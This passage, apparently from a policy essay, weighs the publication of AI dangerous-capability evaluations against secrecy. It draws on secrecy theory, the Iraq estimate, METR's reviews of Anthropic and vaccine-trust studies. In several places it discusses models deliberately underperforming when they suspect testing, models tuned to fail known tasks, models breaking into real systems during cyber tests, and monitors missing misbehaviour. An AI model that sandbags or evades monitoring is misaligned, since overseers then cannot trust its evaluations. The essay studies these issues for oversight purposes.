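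The objection is strong against an official who invokes national security to withhold a whole document after someone has requested it, but weaker against a standing rule that withholds working exploits for, say, 90 days, because nobody has to declare an emergency to apply the rule. Such a rule is compatible with Mokrosinska's argument in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* that citizens authorise officials to make decisions within known limits and do not have to approve the content of each one. Citizens can therefore authorise a policy without seeing its details, as long as they know the limits and can hold officials to them.

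### Deep and shallow secrets

Citizens cannot debate whether officials should keep a secret if they do not know it exists. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls a government secret deep when a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn about it, check it or influence it. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what it is.

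Most secrets fall between these extremes. Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Variety matters as well as number. If 50 officials in one intelligence agency know about a plan, they probably have similar training and outlooks, so telling a few Justice Department lawyers may change the decision more than telling 50 more colleagues would. Timing matters because people who learn of a plan after officials have carried it out can no longer influence it.

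By this measure the unpublished American testing framework is a fairly shallow secret, because officials have admitted that it exists. That admission also made it possible to sue for the framework's release. A FOIA request has to describe the records it seeks, and Pozen points out that nobody can describe a record they have no reason to suspect exists. FOIA, which critics of the framework have relied on, would therefore do little to expose the secrets that most threaten democratic control.

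Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor, warns that writers on secrecy have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal acts. A government might admit that it has a list of firms with early access to Kestrel and still have picked them as a political favour. People who know that a secret exists know what to investigate, but someone still needs access to the withheld information to find any misconduct.

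### What this implies for each layer

The case for publication is strongest for the rules themselves. Thompson's answer depends on publishing them, because people cannot debate what kinds of things officials withhold unless they know the rules for withholding them. Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, distinguishes secret law from secret facts and secret deliberation, and argues that hiding the law undermines the legality and morality of the rules. A voluntary testing framework may not be law in that sense. Mokrosinska also draws a respectable reply from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that a rule can be effective if the people it is meant to guide know it, and those people may all be officials. By that reasoning, a testing framework that only a few large companies have read could still guide those companies. But it would not guide the smaller developers who may one day have to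 follow it, and voters would have no standard for judging the officials who apply it.

A threshold is the only part of the rules that officials may have reason to withhold. They could do so openly by announcing that a threshold exists, that they will reveal it after testing, and that an outside reviewer has recorded it so they cannot change it.

If the public knows that the office is testing Kestrel, a delay in announcing the headline result is a shallow secret, and a published rule about repairing flaws first could justify the delay. If nobody outside has heard of Kestrel, the secret is deep. Timing matters most when a company plans to release a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, because nobody can reliably recall them afterwards. A headline result announced a month after such a release can help voters punish the decision, but by then it is too late to correct it.

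Scores and methods are the hardest findings for advocates of publication to justify disclosing, because Thompson's principle doesn't require officials to publish them. The public could debate the matter and accept headlines alone, which would make the scores shallow secrets that people had agreed to. Advocates therefore also need to show that headlines contain too little information for a sensible debate. Kestrel is an example, since a score of four would have produced a reassuring headline that hid how close the model came to the threshold. People who have seen only headlines can't easily judge what they would gain from the scores, so officials who want consent to this secrecy should at least publish some old findings with their scores.

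Donohue adds that the case for keeping deliberation private weakens as a discussion approaches a decision. Private deliberation lets people try out ideas and change their minds, and James Madison thought the Constitutional Convention would have failed if its debates had been public. The office could keep its evaluators' early arguments about Kestrel private and still publish the reasoning it finally relied on, including any serious disagreement.

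The office can easily justify withholding operational detail under either test. It can tell the public that it has the attack records, describe the kind of software the attacks affect and say when it will release the records. The democratic argument barely supports publishing an exploit, because hardly any voters could use one to judge a decision. It does support letting someone independent check whether what the office calls operational detail really is operational.

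### Oversight in private

Defenders of closed oversight argue that elected representatives should review dangerous findings on voters' behalf, as they do the files behind most government decisions. A congressional committee with security clearances could see all four layers of Kestrel's finding, which is more than most advocates of publication would give the public. Inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from within, could examine how the office reached its decision.

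Pozen supports part of this. He wants officials to tell Congress what they cannot safely tell the public, and notes that rival parties in Congress each have an incentive to expose the other's misconduct. Deeks (2020) argues that giving reasons has benefits even when the reasons are kept secret. Officials who write down their reasoning have to address colleagues who will carry out the decision, later administrations, allies, and a public that might one day read it.

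Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) is sceptical of oversight by legislators and judges, who depend on the executive for most of what they know about secret activity. They may not realise that a document is missing, and they often lack the expertise to dispute an official's claim that disclosure would be dangerous. Secrecy also shields the overseers, because when a committee approves a bad decision in private, voters cannot tell whether it was careless, deceived or too friendly with the agency. Sagar concludes that leaks are a necessary check, but a troubling one because leakers answer to nobody for their judgement about what is safe to reveal.

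Overseers could check AI findings more directly than they can check much secret intelligence. A committee usually cannot interview a spy's informant, but it could hire its own experts to run Kestrel through another 20 attacks and see whether the office had misreported the score. The experts would need the model with its safeguards off and enough time to use it properly. The company decides whether they get either, so the overseers would rely less on the office but more on the company.

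Delayed publication is another reply to Sagar. If the law required the office to publish its files after two years, voters could eventually judge the committee as well as the office, and committee members would know this while they were reading the files. A fixed date would also keep officials from putting off disclosure each time it became awkward. But delayed publication could not undo the harm a decision had already caused.

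Private oversight also cannot replace public disclosure unless it exists. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the American order on AI testing requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies on Congress's behalf. Congress could still use its own powers of inquiry, but the order does not require anyone to tell it when there is something to ask about.

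### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

Governments often publish part of a finding and withhold the rest, and a well-known failure of this approach came before the Iraq war. On 1 October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later the CIA released a public paper on the same subject. Congress voted the following week to authorise the use of force.

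The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a 2004 report. The classified estimate introduced many of its conclusions with phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which told readers that they were looking at an inference. The public paper removed many of these phrases and stated the same conclusions as facts. It also left out or weakened the dissents:

| Subject | Dissent in the classified estimate | Public paper |
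|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq was rebuilding it | Omitted this dissent |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thought they were probably not for enriching uranium | Said that "some" specialists disagreed, without naming the department |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building them mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | Omitted this dissent |

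Leaving out the Energy Department's name mattered in the case of the tubes because the department employed the government's leading experts on uranium centrifuges. Readers would have given the disagreement more weight if they had known it came from the department.

Hardly any of this protected a secret source. The words "we judge" reveal nothing about how an agency gets its information. An AI testing office would make the same mistake if it announced that Kestrel "cannot carry out serious attacks" when its evaluators had reached that conclusion with low confidence, after three days of testing, and over a second team's objections. Those caveats would give an attacker little help. They belong with the scores and method, and a policy of publishing only headlines would always omit them.

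The episode also raises doubts about private oversight. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, dissents included, but according to later press accounts, only a handful of senators read past its summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read it, pressed the CIA to declassify more, and voted against the war, but he could not quote the secret passages to voters. The public had no way of knowing at the time how few senators had read the full estimate.

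Publishing the whole estimate would have shown, while Congress was still deciding, that the experts disagreed and what they disagreed about. It might not have prevented the war, and it would also have spread errors. The committee found that most of the main judgements in the classified version were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Chinen cites Amy Gutmann and Thompson, who argue in their discussion of the same debate that when a government's main reason for war turns out to be false, this calls into question both the war and the government's respect for its citizens.

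### Whether the right reaches companies' findings

The argument so far has been about officials, but companies do most dangerous capability testing, and they are not the public's agents. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* describes the right to know as a claim that individuals hold against a government. Nobody elected the managers of Kestrel's company, and they do not run it on voters' behalf. Some writers argue that citizens own government information because their taxes paid for it. That argument could cover a public office's test of Kestrel, but not a test the company paid for itself.

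The right extends to a company's finding when officials rely on it. If the office clears Kestrel because the company reported a score of four, that score is part of the basis for a public decision, and voters have the same reason to see it as if officials had run the test. The company may have a fair claim to protect trade secrets in the report, but that is a reason to remove particular passages, not to treat the office's decision as a private matter.

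Findings that no official has used need a different argument. The distinction between deep and shallow secrets helps here because, as Pozen recounts, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele first developed it in 1988 for disputes between private parties. A buyer who knows that a seller is hiding something can ask about it or walk away, but one who suspects nothing can do neither, so Scheppele thought the law should normally forbid deep secrets between the parties to a deal. Such a rule would help a security firm that buys access to Kestrel, but it doesn't obviously help a hospital that has never dealt with the company and whose network is attacked by someone using the model.

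The hospital's case rests on power and risk. Bok was suspicious of secrecy combined with power, and a company can hold great power over people who are not its customers. If it exposes strangers to a serious danger, they have a moral claim to know enough to protect themselves or to object. But that claim leaves unclear what the company must publish and when. Voters can ask their legislature to specify this in a disclosure law, and the legislature can then weigh trade secrets and security in public. For purely private findings, then, the right to know is mostly a claim on lawmakers to make companies disclose, rather than a claim each citizen can make directly against the company.

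Suppose Kestrel's company decided the model was too dangerous to sell and kept it for its own staff. The company might never ask an official to clear it, so people outside the company might not know the model existed.

A disclosure law that applied only when a company released a model would not cover the findings about Kestrel while the model stayed inside its company, however many attacks it completed. Yet an unreleased model can still be stolen, escape its controls, or give the company abilities that neither its customers nor the government knows about.

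An employee might tell a reporter about Kestrel, which would make a fairly deep secret shallower. But relying on leaks troubled Sagar, since the public would learn only what insiders were willing to say. A modest legal duty could inform the public more reliably, if only in part, by requiring companies to disclose within a fixed time that they hold a model above a stated level of capability, that they have tested it for dangerous abilities, and which independent body has seen the results. These disclosures would not give an attacker a method, though a thief might learn from them which company to target. A legislature would have to weigh that risk against leaving voters unaware that there was anything to ask about.

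## What outside researchers can check when results are open

Voters rely on researchers, journalists and rival firms to examine the evidence and debate it in public, because few voters will calculate a confidence interval themselves. The democratic case for publishing findings therefore depends partly on whether seeing more of a finding helps these outsiders catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

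### How a test can mislead

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the reasoning behind most dangerous capability evaluations. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design simpler tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do the simpler tasks. If the model fails, they infer that it probably can't do the harmful thing either. This inference works only if an attacker would have to be able to do the simpler task. Suppose all 20 attacks in Kestrel's test begin with a flaw in a web server. A model that was poor at finding such flaws but good at tricking employees into giving up their passwords would score badly and still be dangerous.

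Evaluators also have to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. A model that lacks the right software tools, gives up early or gets only one attempt will score below its real ability. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills when it allowed one attempt per task, and about 0.72 when it later recalculated the score to allow several. Anthropic got 0.21 from its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research tasks, where METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between them was ten times the gap between Sonnet 3.6 and its successor, which scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it.

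Repeated attempts matter this much because small chances add up. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. The 89% figure better describes the danger when an attacker can fail unnoticed and keep trying, but an attacker who sets off an alarm may get only one chance.

Chance can also mislead careful evaluators. Suppose Kestrel's true success rate is 30%, a little above the 25% at which its company restricts a model. In a single test of 20 attacks, it would complete four or fewer about 24% of the time, and the company would then release it without restriction. If the company ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below the threshold would rise to about 56%.

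A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, for instance by failing on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that nobody knew how to justify assuming that evaluators had reached the limit of what such a model could do. The problem remains unsolved. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

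### Results before and after safeguards

Most companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block dangerous answers, so a test with these safeguards on measures something different from a test with them off. Suppose Kestrel completes seven of 20 attacks without safeguards and one with them, because it refuses most of the others. If the company reports only the result with safeguards, Kestrel looks nearly harmless, but someone who gets around the safeguards or steals the model will have the version that completed seven. Reporting only the result without safeguards overstates the danger from ordinary users, provided the safeguards hold. Readers need both results to see how much of the protection depends on the safeguards.

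The 2025 position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* examined the safety disclosures of leading companies. It found that they rarely tested models both before and after applying safety mitigations, that their methods were not standardised, and that their results were often too vague to inform policy. It recommends that the law require companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, while public reports would only have to meet minimum standards of transparency.

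Outsiders cannot easily measure how a model scores without its safeguards, because models are sold with the safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues point out that usage limits can also stop testers from running enough trials for a statistically meaningful result. The score without safeguards has to come from the company or from someone it has given special access.

If a report describes the test method, readers can see whether the company tested only the safeguarded version of its model. They couldn't tell this from the headline "Kestrel fell below the threshold" alone.

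### What readers could see in the 2025 reports

In spring 2025 the leading companies published some of their scores and methods, so outsiders could compare the evidence with the conclusions. Much of the evidence did not support the conclusions, or at least nobody had explained how it did.

OpenAI gave results for its o3 model on four biology tests. The model did well on the first and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to but below its "high" risk level, without stating what result would have put the model above it. Google DeepMind reported results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, two of which the earlier model had already passed, but gave no figure for how much better.

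Readers in 2025 could not tell how the published scores led to the published conclusions. If only the conclusions had been published, readers would not have known that anything needed explaining. The conclusions may well have been right, as the laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 suggests for biology, and these models are now obsolete.

McCaslin and colleagues designed their reporting standard, STREAM, to fill gaps like these. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers chemical and biological tests. Its criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test addresses, how evaluators built and graded it, how they drew out the model's ability, the model's performance, the performance of people or another benchmark used for comparison, and how evaluators interpreted the result. Under the standard, reports should also state how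 long a company had to study the results before releasing the model, because results that arrive just before a release are unlikely to change it.

In one of their examples, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published test about biology laboratory protocols with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. The change probably improved the test, but unless the report documented it carefully, readers could compare o3's score with other models' published scores on the original without realizing that the tests were different.

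The *STREAM* standard measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a bad test with a complete report could score highly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow. The reports predate the standard, so the comparison can show what information readers lacked, but not that a company broke a commitment.

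### Which errors each layer exposes

How much an outsider has to see depends on the error:

| Error | Least disclosure that exposes it | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear threshold | Layers 1 and 2: the rule and the headline result | A threshold the company moved after seeing the score |
| Testing only with safeguards on | Layer 3: which safeguards were active | Safeguards the company only partly removed |
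| Too few trials | Layer 3: the number of tasks and attempts | Runs the company left out |
| Weak elicitation | Layer 3: tools, attempts, computing budget and comparison scores | Better techniques that nobody tried |
| Mistakes in scoring or set-up | Often layer 4: records of individual attempts | Mistakes the records don't show |
| A model that suspects a test | Often layer 4: records of the model's reasoning | Suspicions the model never puts into words |

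Layer 3 exposes most of these errors, and people outside the usual institutions can use it. METR publishes estimates of models' "time horizons", meaning roughly the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. On 29 November 2026, a pseudonymous writer, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR had treated the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it came from a few successful attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results.

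METR's best-known claim held up in the reanalysis, where the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less reliable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, so checks of this kind may be becoming easy enough for many more people to do.

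ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time. Nobody could use a list of how long people took to finish tasks to attack a network, so under the policy of publishing everything except operational detail, METR would normally release the list with the names removed.

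METR (2026) found a similar mistake when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether the company's models could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. METR had seen non-public material, but anyone with the anonymous survey answers could have found the miscount.

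Some mistakes only show up in the raw records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. The tests told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An account of the method written at the time would have wrongly described an isolated network. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

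In this case, the prospect of an outside reader helped before that person had read anything. But the case gives little support for publishing such records online, because they describe successful attacks on real organisations and hardly anyone could search 481 million of them. It better supports letting a qualified outsider read them.

### Leaked tests and tuned models

Published test questions can end up in later models' training data along with their answers, which evaluators call contamination. If Kestrel's 20 attacks were public, its successor might complete 15 of them by recalling the solutions, yet do no better than Kestrel on an unfamiliar network.

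When a test measures a dangerous capability, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but false alarms can still keep a useful model from people who need it and lead officials to ignore the next warning. Public test material might also help a model recognise that it is being tested, which would make it easier for the model to fail deliberately.

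Deliberate tuning is a separate problem. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to get the best score on a benchmark. On a dangerous capability test, a company may instead want a low score, and could train its model to refuse or fail the known tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. McCaslin and colleagues treat selective safety testing as a future concern and do not report having found it.

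Evaluators can look for both problems by keeping a second set of tasks private. If Kestrel's successor completed 15 of the 20 public attacks but only seven of 20 private ones of equal difficulty, a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in 40. Tuning is harder to detect. If a model completed two of the public attacks and seven of the private ones, the result would look suspicious, but a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in eight. Detecting tuning reliably would take far more than 20 tasks in each set.

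The objection is therefore a strong reason not to publish every live test question, but a weak reason to withhold scores, the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards, because none of these gives a model an answer to memorise.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's Risk Report offers the clearest recent comparison between a public safety report and its private version. The 186-page public version, published in August 2026, covers February to July. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR read the internal version and published its assessment on 20 October.

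In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

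Monitoring here means checking what models do inside the company, so that someone can notice and stop harmful behaviour. The public report covers this in detail, with an appendix that describes the monitoring and how Anthropic evaluated it. A careful reader could still have ended up with too favourable a view of the monitoring, and nothing in the public text would have shown by how much.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples. An account of what the monitors missed could show a dishonest employee, an intruder or a later model how to avoid them, which would make it operational detail. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), reports that Anthropic omitted some weaknesses from the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Those may or may not be the examples that changed METR's mind. The same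 commentary notes that Anthropic publicly admitted an eleven-month gap in one of its chemical and biological filters, so the company did not withhold everything embarrassing.

The withheld examples support giving outside experts private access, because without it nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the public evidence was too favourable. They also support publication, though more of METR's verdict than of the examples. If METR had reported only to Anthropic's managers, everyone else would have kept the mistaken impression. Anthropic could also have corrected much of that impression by publishing the number of known cases of bad behaviour and how many its monitors had missed, without describing any.

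The review's terms limit how far readers can rely on it. METR called it "relatively lightweight", and it relied solely on the internal report, so the reviewers could not check the report against Anthropic's records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed no conclusion in response to the company's comments. A critical review is more credible when the company could have vetoed it but didn't, but readers who see only favourable reviews can't tell whether a company has vetoed others.

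One bad comparison also doesn't show that public versions are generally misleading. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public text, and they judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot, states that no redacted information mattered to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. Only someone who has read both the full and public versions of a report can tell whether the public one is fair.

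### Private access in place of publication

Defenders of secrecy can reply that vetted reviewers provide most of the benefit of publication at much less risk. These reviewers can also find some errors better than the public could, because they can be given access to the model itself, which even full publication of a finding would not include. The surest way to discover that evaluators failed to draw out an ability is to try harder to draw it out of the model.

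Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators. They think these match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only, with minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
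| AL2 | Some view of the model's internals, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including internal activity and further training, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the test |

At the first level of access, evaluators of Kestrel could ask it to attack a network and read its replies. If they could also read the reasoning it wrote out before answering, they might see whether it had refused or had been unable to carry out the attack. With full access, they could train it further on cyberattacks and see whether a hidden ability appeared. Longer access also gives evaluators time to design new tests and repair faulty ones. Charnock and colleagues give a range from no access before release to more than 20 working days, rather than recommending one fixed period.

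Access has risks too. An evaluator could leak what it learned, accidentally carry one company's methods to another, or use an unguarded model for an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, activity logs and nondisclosure agreements. But a reviewer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement may be unable to explain a verdict.

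Attackers also target outside reviewers. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. If a small nonprofit held the records of Kestrel's seven attacks, a thief might target it instead of the company.

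Critics doubt that such reviewers are independent enough. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff, close social ties to the people it would be checking, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had itself disclosed the social ties, and that it shared a research centre with staff from AI companies. The October review shows that METR will criticise Anthropic strongly, but it doesn't resolve the objection about authority, because a company can tolerate criticism for years and then end the arrangement when the criticism becomes too damaging.

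The arrangement has since become more open. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and it gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, as the journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported. The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk.

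In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and printed a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that fears a reckless race might sincerely consider that a safety reason, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason. A policy of withholding only what an attacker could use directly would rule out most redactions of this kind.

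Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Private review is the weakest substitute for publication when evidence is this ambiguous. One competent reader can settle whether an exploit worked, but interpreting ambiguous evidence may require a reader with different assumptions to notice what the first group missed, and a company has no obvious way to know in advance whom to invite. Because the data was published, ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on a web forum, did not need an office and a staff account, which would have been hard to justify.

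A few vetted reviewers could confirm in private that Kestrel's seven successes were genuine and that it had not held back on the other 13 attacks. But deciding whether seven out of 20 is low enough to release the model partly means judging how much risk other people should bear, and access to the attack records gives the reviewers no special authority to decide that.

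## Whether openness makes regulators more trusted

Advocates of publication expect it to increase trust in regulators as well as expose mistakes. They argue that if an AI testing office keeps its results to itself, people will suspect it of making errors, favouring some companies, or serving the industry it ought to be checking (what political scientists call capture). Critics of CAISI's closeness to the White House already have such suspicions. Greater trust would count as a benefit under premise 5, that publication does less harm than good.

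Trust is people's attitude towards the office, whereas trustworthiness depends on whether the office is honest, competent and reliable. If the office reviewing Kestrel had left the model's safeguards on by mistake and told nobody, the public might still trust it and be wrong to. The philosopher Onora O'Neill remarks in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that misplaced trust is valuable mostly to people in the business of duping others.

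A loss of trust is therefore not always bad. If publication exposed the mistake with Kestrel's safeguards, trust in the office ought to fall, at least until the office repaired its procedures. The benefit worth claiming is that publication helps people judge whether the office deserves their trust.

Trust in the office also differs from confidence in the product. Someone who reads that Kestrel can break into networks may lose confidence in Kestrel but trust the office more for reporting it.

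### O'Neill's case against openness

The best-known doubts about openness come from O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). She argues that deception damages trust but secrecy often doesn't. Patients trust doctors who keep their records confidential, and people trust friends without wanting to know everything about their private lives. Openness may even make people less honest. A head teacher who knows that anyone can read a reference will write a bland one, and public reports may underplay whatever is sensitive.

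She also thinks that large amounts of unsorted information mostly confuse people. In her view, people judge well whom to trust when they can trace a particular claim to its source and check it, or question whoever made it.

The distinction between secrecy and deception is useful for AI findings. An office can withhold the records of Kestrel's attacks without deceiving anyone if it announces that it is doing so. But it may mislead the public by announcing a reassuring score without saying that it tested the model with its safeguards on, even if it leaves out nothing else. O'Neill's argument therefore does little to weaken the case for publishing scores and methods. It is a stronger objection to the idea that publishing every record would reassure people, since few citizens could get through Anthropic's Risk Report, let alone the transcripts behind it.

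Simplifying the information can also distort it. O'Neill notes in her lecture on auditors that school league tables are easy to read only because they treat exam marks in different subjects as equivalent. A single danger score for each AI model would have the same fault, because it would have to treat skill at attacking networks as interchangeable with skill at writing virus protocols.

O'Neill recommends that institutions account for their work to people who have enough time and experience to assess the evidence, and who report their own judgement. METR's reviews of Anthropic roughly fit this model. The public then has to trust METR, but she accepts that no system of checks removes the need for trust.

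Her historical evidence is weaker. She observes that reported trust in British institutions fell as they became more open and more heavily audited. Many other things changed in those years, and in the same lectures she doubts that polls show any real fall in trust. Her partial reply is that she is judging the reformers by their own measure. That is a fair criticism of the reformers, but it doesn't show that openness caused the decline.

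### Experiments on vaccines

The closest experiments concern vaccines, where a health authority, like an AI testing office, has to tell people about the risks of a product that somebody else makes. Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues ran preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. They reported in 2021 that openness about the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines made people less willing to accept a vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either. *Vaccine communication*, a 2026 review, adds that vague reassurance may erode trust and encourage conspiracy beliefs.

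For an AI testing office, this suggests that an alarming report on Kestrel could lose the company customers while making people more willing to believe the office next time. Officials who also want businesses to adopt AI might notice only the lost customers and conclude that publication had failed. Still, turning down a useful product can do real harm. People who refuse a good vaccine can get ill, and a hospital that turned down Kestrel might miss flaws in its own network that the tool would have found.

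A British experiment in April 2021 tested how trustworthy people found the message itself. According to The Communication Initiative, researchers randomly assigned 2,928 adults to read one of three texts about COVID-19 vaccines. They compared a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website with a balanced approach that set out risks as well as benefits and admitted uncertainty. Balance did not make the message less trustworthy, according to the Harvard School of Public Health, and it made the message slightly more trustworthy to people who had started out neutral or negative about the vaccine, the group regulators have most trouble reaching.

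Confident announcements can also backfire later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults either a confident government announcement about how well vaccines worked or one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. People who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government than those who had read the uncertain one. Their willingness to get a vaccine also fell 0.34 standard deviations further, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 0.56, so the true difference could be quite small.

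AI testing offices are especially vulnerable to this kind of reversal, because better elicitation can later raise a model's score. An office that flatly announced that Kestrel "cannot attack defended networks" might have to retract the claim within months.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives some support to O'Neill's point about comprehension. In its survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 61% felt that key information was missing, but about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. Respondents may be wrong about the reasons for their attitudes, and the survey excluded people who were not hesitant. Still, an office that responded by releasing more technical detail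 would address the less common complaint.

The vaccine results may not fully apply to AI. Health authorities were recommending the product, so admitting its faults went against their apparent interest, and people tend to believe such admissions. An office whose job is to look for dangers gains less credibility by reporting one. People also can't opt out of being on a network that someone attacks with Kestrel the way they can refuse a vaccine. The experiments tested short messages written for ordinary readers, so they are decent evidence for a candid summary but almost no evidence about the effect of publishing scores and methods in full.

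### Studies of government transparency

There is much more research on openness in government generally. Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed 187 studies published between 1990 and 2015 and asked, among other questions, which goals transparency tends to achieve and which it doesn't. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* pooled 436 estimates from 49 studies and found that transparency had a positive average effect of 0.13 on trust.

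An effect of 0.13 is small on either of the common scales. If it is a correlation, differences in transparency would be associated with less than 2% of the variation in trust. If it is a difference between two groups in standard deviations, a random person from the group shown more would be more trusting than a random person from the other group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

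Studies that report a positive link between transparency and trust may overstate it. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Ripamonti points out that many of them measured the two from the same source, such as one survey. Someone who likes the government may well call it both open and trustworthy, which would produce a correlation even if openness changed nothing. Experiments avoid this problem, and their results are more ambiguous.

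Some of the ambiguity may come from experiments that are too small. A researcher would need about 930 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. A trial the size of Batteux and colleagues' would detect it only about one time in five. Ripamonti also notes that most studies examine how people react to the information and few examine the act of disclosing it. For AI findings, disclosure itself may matter more, since people could give an office credit for publishing Kestrel's scores without reading them.

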